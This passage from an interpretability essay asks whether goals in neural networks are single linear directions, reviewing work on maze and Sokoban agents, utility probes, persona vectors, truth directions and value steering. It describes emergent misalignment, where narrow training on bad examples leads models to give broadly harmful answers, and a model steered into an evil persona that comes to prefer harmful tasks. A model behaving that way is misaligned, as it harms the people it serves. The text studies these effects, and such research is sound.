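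In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith remarks that a vaguer definition of "feature" can rescue the hypothesis, and calls this a common move. But if any nonlinear map may define the features, we can no longer learn much about the network from a linear goal over them, for the same reason that unrestricted alignment maps can match almost any algorithm.

Formulas that agree on all seven days at their usual intensity can also disagree on other activations. The linear readout of three circles, the sum of three waves in the angle, and the pair of thresholds all give Monday and Thursday a value of 1 and every other day 0. If the network represents Tuesday at twice the usual intensity, every coordinate doubles. The linear readout then gives −0.29, the sum of waves gives 0, and the thresholds give 1.82, which is higher than their value for Monday at its usual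 intensity. Weekday activations in GPT-2 vary mainly in intensity, so the choice between these formulas could affect predictions about ordinary text.

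## Whether goal-related features in trained networks are single directions

The goal about Mondays and Thursdays was a made-up example, because researchers found circles and onion representations while studying calendars and lists rather than goals. The other nonlinear findings in Lee and colleagues' survey are about subjects such as numbers and the periodic table, and none is about a goal or a value. The linear features it lists include honesty, sycophancy and political perspective. Features close to goals may tend to be directions, or researchers may have mostly studied them with methods that look for directions.

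It is fairly easy to show that moving activations along a direction changes a network's behaviour. It is harder to show that only that direction encodes a goal, because the network may encode the same information elsewhere. It is harder still to show that the direction encodes the whole goal, including what the network pursues and under which conditions.

### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including the distance to the cheese from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, predicted with 82% accuracy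 whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71% accurate. A description of this network's goals therefore needs to include both what it pursues and under what conditions.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were strongly active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move where the routes diverge changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze.

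Each possible location of the cheese thus has its own activation in a channel, much like the one-hot code for dog breeds. Although a direction can represent the cheese being at a particular location, the goal of going to the cheese wherever it is isn't a single direction, because it depends on the whole grid and on the later layers that turn an active spot into a route. Other parts of the network also carry information about the cheese's location, since moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels.

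The team also computed a "cheese vector" for each maze by subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, often with the same result as hiding the cheese from the network, but adding it had no effect. The vector may therefore encode the cheese's location rather than the strength of the network's tendency to head for it. A second vector, for the top right corner, worked when added but not when subtracted. If the tendency to head for each target were proportional to a projection, both adding and subtracting should have worked, unless the effect had already reached its limit.

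### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned to play it on an 8 by 8 board. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for its own square, and it did far better than a probe given the board instead.

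The predictions for all the squares together form a plan. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving. To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by taking the long route.

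| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random vectors | Route of a box | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Intervening along directions is therefore enough to change the agent's plan, most clearly its own route. But the experiment changed only how the agent put the boxes on their targets. The probes do not show where the network represents the aim of putting them there, or whether it represents that aim separately.

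This recurrent memory also holds a sequence, but it does not need the magnitude coding of an onion representation. Each layer's memory has 2,048 activations divided among the squares, compared with 48 or 64 activations in the smallest networks that repeated lists. The order of the moves does not need a separate code, because following the arrows from square to square recovers it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later showed that the plans of an agent with this architecture can be read directly from individual channels, without training probes.

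### Preferences in language models

Researchers have come closest to a goal written as a number by measuring language models' choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave each outcome $x$ a utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and fitted these numbers to the choices. In the fitted model, the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

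$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

They then trained linear probes to predict the means and variances from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that linear probes can read utility from the activations, but not that the models use it to choose.

A direction for utility is also compatible with a nonlinear dependence on the things the model values. When the options were quantities of some good, Mazeika and colleagues often got a very good fit with

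$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. A goal with a fixed weight per unit would misstate this preference, even if the model later stores the resulting utility along a single direction.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether changing activations along a single direction changes a model's choices. They had two models choose between tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from each model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B. In Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength of this change across the reported range, the probability that the model chose the first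 task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

This is the strongest evidence so far that one direction can control a language model's choices. To see what the direction represents, Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to play an evil character. The probe's scores had averaged 4.52 points higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones, but under the new instructions they were 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks. The scores from a probe trained on another model's encoding of the same text did not reverse, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change. The direction seems to represent how good a task is from the point of view of the character the model is playing.

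This single direction does not determine what a character likes. The same direction steered all six of the other characters tested, but the original probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's utilities at only 0.24, or about 6% of their variance. The probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, so it responds to more than preferences between tasks. Predicting the model's choices in a new situation would require knowing how the model turns a description of a task and a character into a position along this direction, and that rule is most of what people mean by the model's goals.

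### Personas and emergent misalignment

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automatically derived steering directions from descriptions of character traits. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), Xu, Xu and Wu pointed out that some traits in this and similar work are hard to steer or can only be steered up to a point, and that combined traits often behave differently than the sum of their vectors predicts. They suspected that the space of personas is curved.

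Researchers gave three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 persona descriptions and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. The resulting points occupied roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. The researchers then tested whether personas that behave alike also have averaged activations that are close together. Each test used a distance measure to pick which of two personas behaved more like a third, so guessing would score 50%.

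| Distance measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, after rescaling the axes | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Path through neighbouring personas | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Path through neighbours, with local rescaling | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Part of the improvement comes from rescaling the axes, which is a linear operation and so isn't evidence of curvature. The rest supports a curved set, though even the best measure got about a third of the comparisons wrong. Steering from one persona to another along the curved path also gave more consistent characters than steering along a straight line, but mainly for pairs where the two paths differed most. Where the paths nearly coincided, the methods performed about equally well.

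These results concern the whole collection of personas. The collection can span 20 dimensions and be curved even if a single trait, such as caution, varies along one direction within it. The results are therefore better evidence against using a straight line to move between two complete personas than against using a single direction to describe one trait.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looks for the cause in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any such training. The model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and Nadaf recorded the differences between the activations. Each of four subject areas gave a four-dimensional subspace,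 and the four subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout training on bad examples. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension made no difference. Adding the subspace's contribution to the original model produced misaligned answers without any further training, with a rate of up to 45.4% when the most was added. The subspace is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and in this model the training could not produce it without the subspace.

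But removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the bad examples, so the subspace carries more than broad misalignment. The experiment also doesn't establish how many of its dimensions matter. Models trained separately on different bad advice shared one direction with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 expected by chance, which suggests that much of the effect may lie along a single line. It is too early to equate that line with misalignment itself. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a similar direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and cautions that the direction may partly reflect the answers' content or style.

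### Truth and negation

A goal such as honesty would depend on which statements the model represents as true. Several teams have studied whether models represent truth in one dimension or more, and negation explains much of their disagreement.

For a statement about whether a city is in a given country, let $q$ be 1 if the city is in that country and −1 if it is not, and let $n$ be 1 if the statement is plain and −1 if it is negated. The statement is true when $qn = 1$. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true because $q$ and $n$ are both −1. No weighted sum of $q$ and $n$ gives this product, just as no weighted sum gave the colour of a disc in the Othello network. A model that stores only $q$ and $n$ as directions therefore has no direction for truth until it computes $qn$ and stores that as a direction too.

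*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) appears to show models partway through this computation. In layer 7, a direction that classifies plain statements correctly but negated ones backwards, as $q$ would, accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a direction that works for both kinds accounted for about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction dominated. The two-dimensional truth subspace that Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 may therefore be a stage in the processing, and the number of dimensions depends on the layer. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2 that together encode truth and negation, including one for $q$ and one for $n$.

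Two other results are weaker evidence for extra dimensions than they appear. In a small Qwen model, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found an axis that ranked a true statement above a false one 93.8% of the time, while a full linear probe reached 98.9%. But a linear probe for a yes-or-no question also uses a single direction, so the gap shows only that the first axis was not the best one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that their directions were not opposites. Truth and falsehood may be partly separate features, but a probe's direction also depends on which other features it has to ignore, as with the probes for "cat" and "happy", and those may differ between the two tasks.

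### Human values in a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors for 20 values have the same arrangement. In the ideal circle, neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so the vectors for two values $k$ steps apart should have cosine similarity $\cos(18°k)$.

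They compared seven ways of finding the vectors in Qwen 3.5 9B. Four used the differences in activations between answers that express a value and answers that do not. The similarities between their vectors had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the ideal circle. The other three methods adjusted a vector or an activation shift until the model gave the desired answers, and their correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance. Yet both groups steered the model towards a chosen value about equally well.

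In this experiment each value has its own direction, and the circle describes the angles between the directions. A goal could therefore still be a weighted sum, but the weights would not act independently. In a perfect circle, equal weights on self-direction and conformity would cancel, as Monday and Thursday nearly did. The measured correlations are consistent with a good deal of structure outside the circle. They were lower in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, where the best method reached 0.33.

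The difference between the methods showed up only when the team looked at effects on values other than the one they were steering. Vectors that matched the circle better tended to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposing ones, while vectors optimised for the desired answers had less predictable side effects.

### What linear tools can detect

In the survey by Lee and colleagues, the largest group of papers assumes the linear representation hypothesis to justify its methods. These methods can fail to find a direction, but when they find one, they cannot show what else is there besides it.

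Suppose a network values a task at

$$u = a + 0.5\,pq,$$

where $a$ varies from task to task with a variance of 1, and $p$ and $q$ are each 1 or −1 at random. The activation holds $a$, $p$ and $q$ in three separate coordinates, and later layers compute the product. The best linear probe for $u$ reads only $a$, because neither $p$ nor $q$ is correlated with $u$. Its predictions still correlate with $u$ at 0.89, which is similar to what Gilg and colleagues found.

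Steering looks even better, because adding 3 to $a$ for one task and subtracting 3 for the other changes the difference between their values by 6, while the products can change it by at most 1. The network therefore almost always picks the task whose $a$ was raised. Both tests would suggest that the network's preferences lie along one direction, although a fifth of the variation in them comes from a product that the direction does not contain. Nothing suggests that Gemma works like this, and noise in the measured utilities could explain why the real probe was imperfect. But we would see a high correlation and successful steering in either case.

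Removing the direction, by setting $a$ to its average for every task, is more informative. The network in the example still prefers tasks where $p$ and $q$ match, which reveals the second carrier. A nonlinear probe could also find this carrier, as long as the probe is too simple to compute the preference itself.

Failed steering is equally hard to interpret. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences between matching and non-matching activations pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has a nonlinear representation that one direction approximates badly. That may be right, but noisy examples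 or a dataset that mixes several linear features would produce the same pattern.

Braun also found that vectors from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A single underlying direction could explain this. If two vectors of equal length are each at 45 degrees to that direction, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other, their cosine similarity is only 0.5, but they have the same effect along that direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) likewise keeps the assumption that contributions add. It attributes uneven steering results partly to the component of the steering vector that is perpendicular to the intended change.

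Steering can fail because the push is too strong. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that the log-odds of the preferred answer at first rise almost in proportion to the steering strength, but the effect collapses once the activations leave their usual range. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which misaligned answers became more common and then less common at high strengths as the text degenerated. Gilg and colleagues found a different limit when they steered only one of two harmless tasks. Pushing its value down controlled the choice completely, but pushing it up had only a small effect, probably because the model already rated most such tasks highly.
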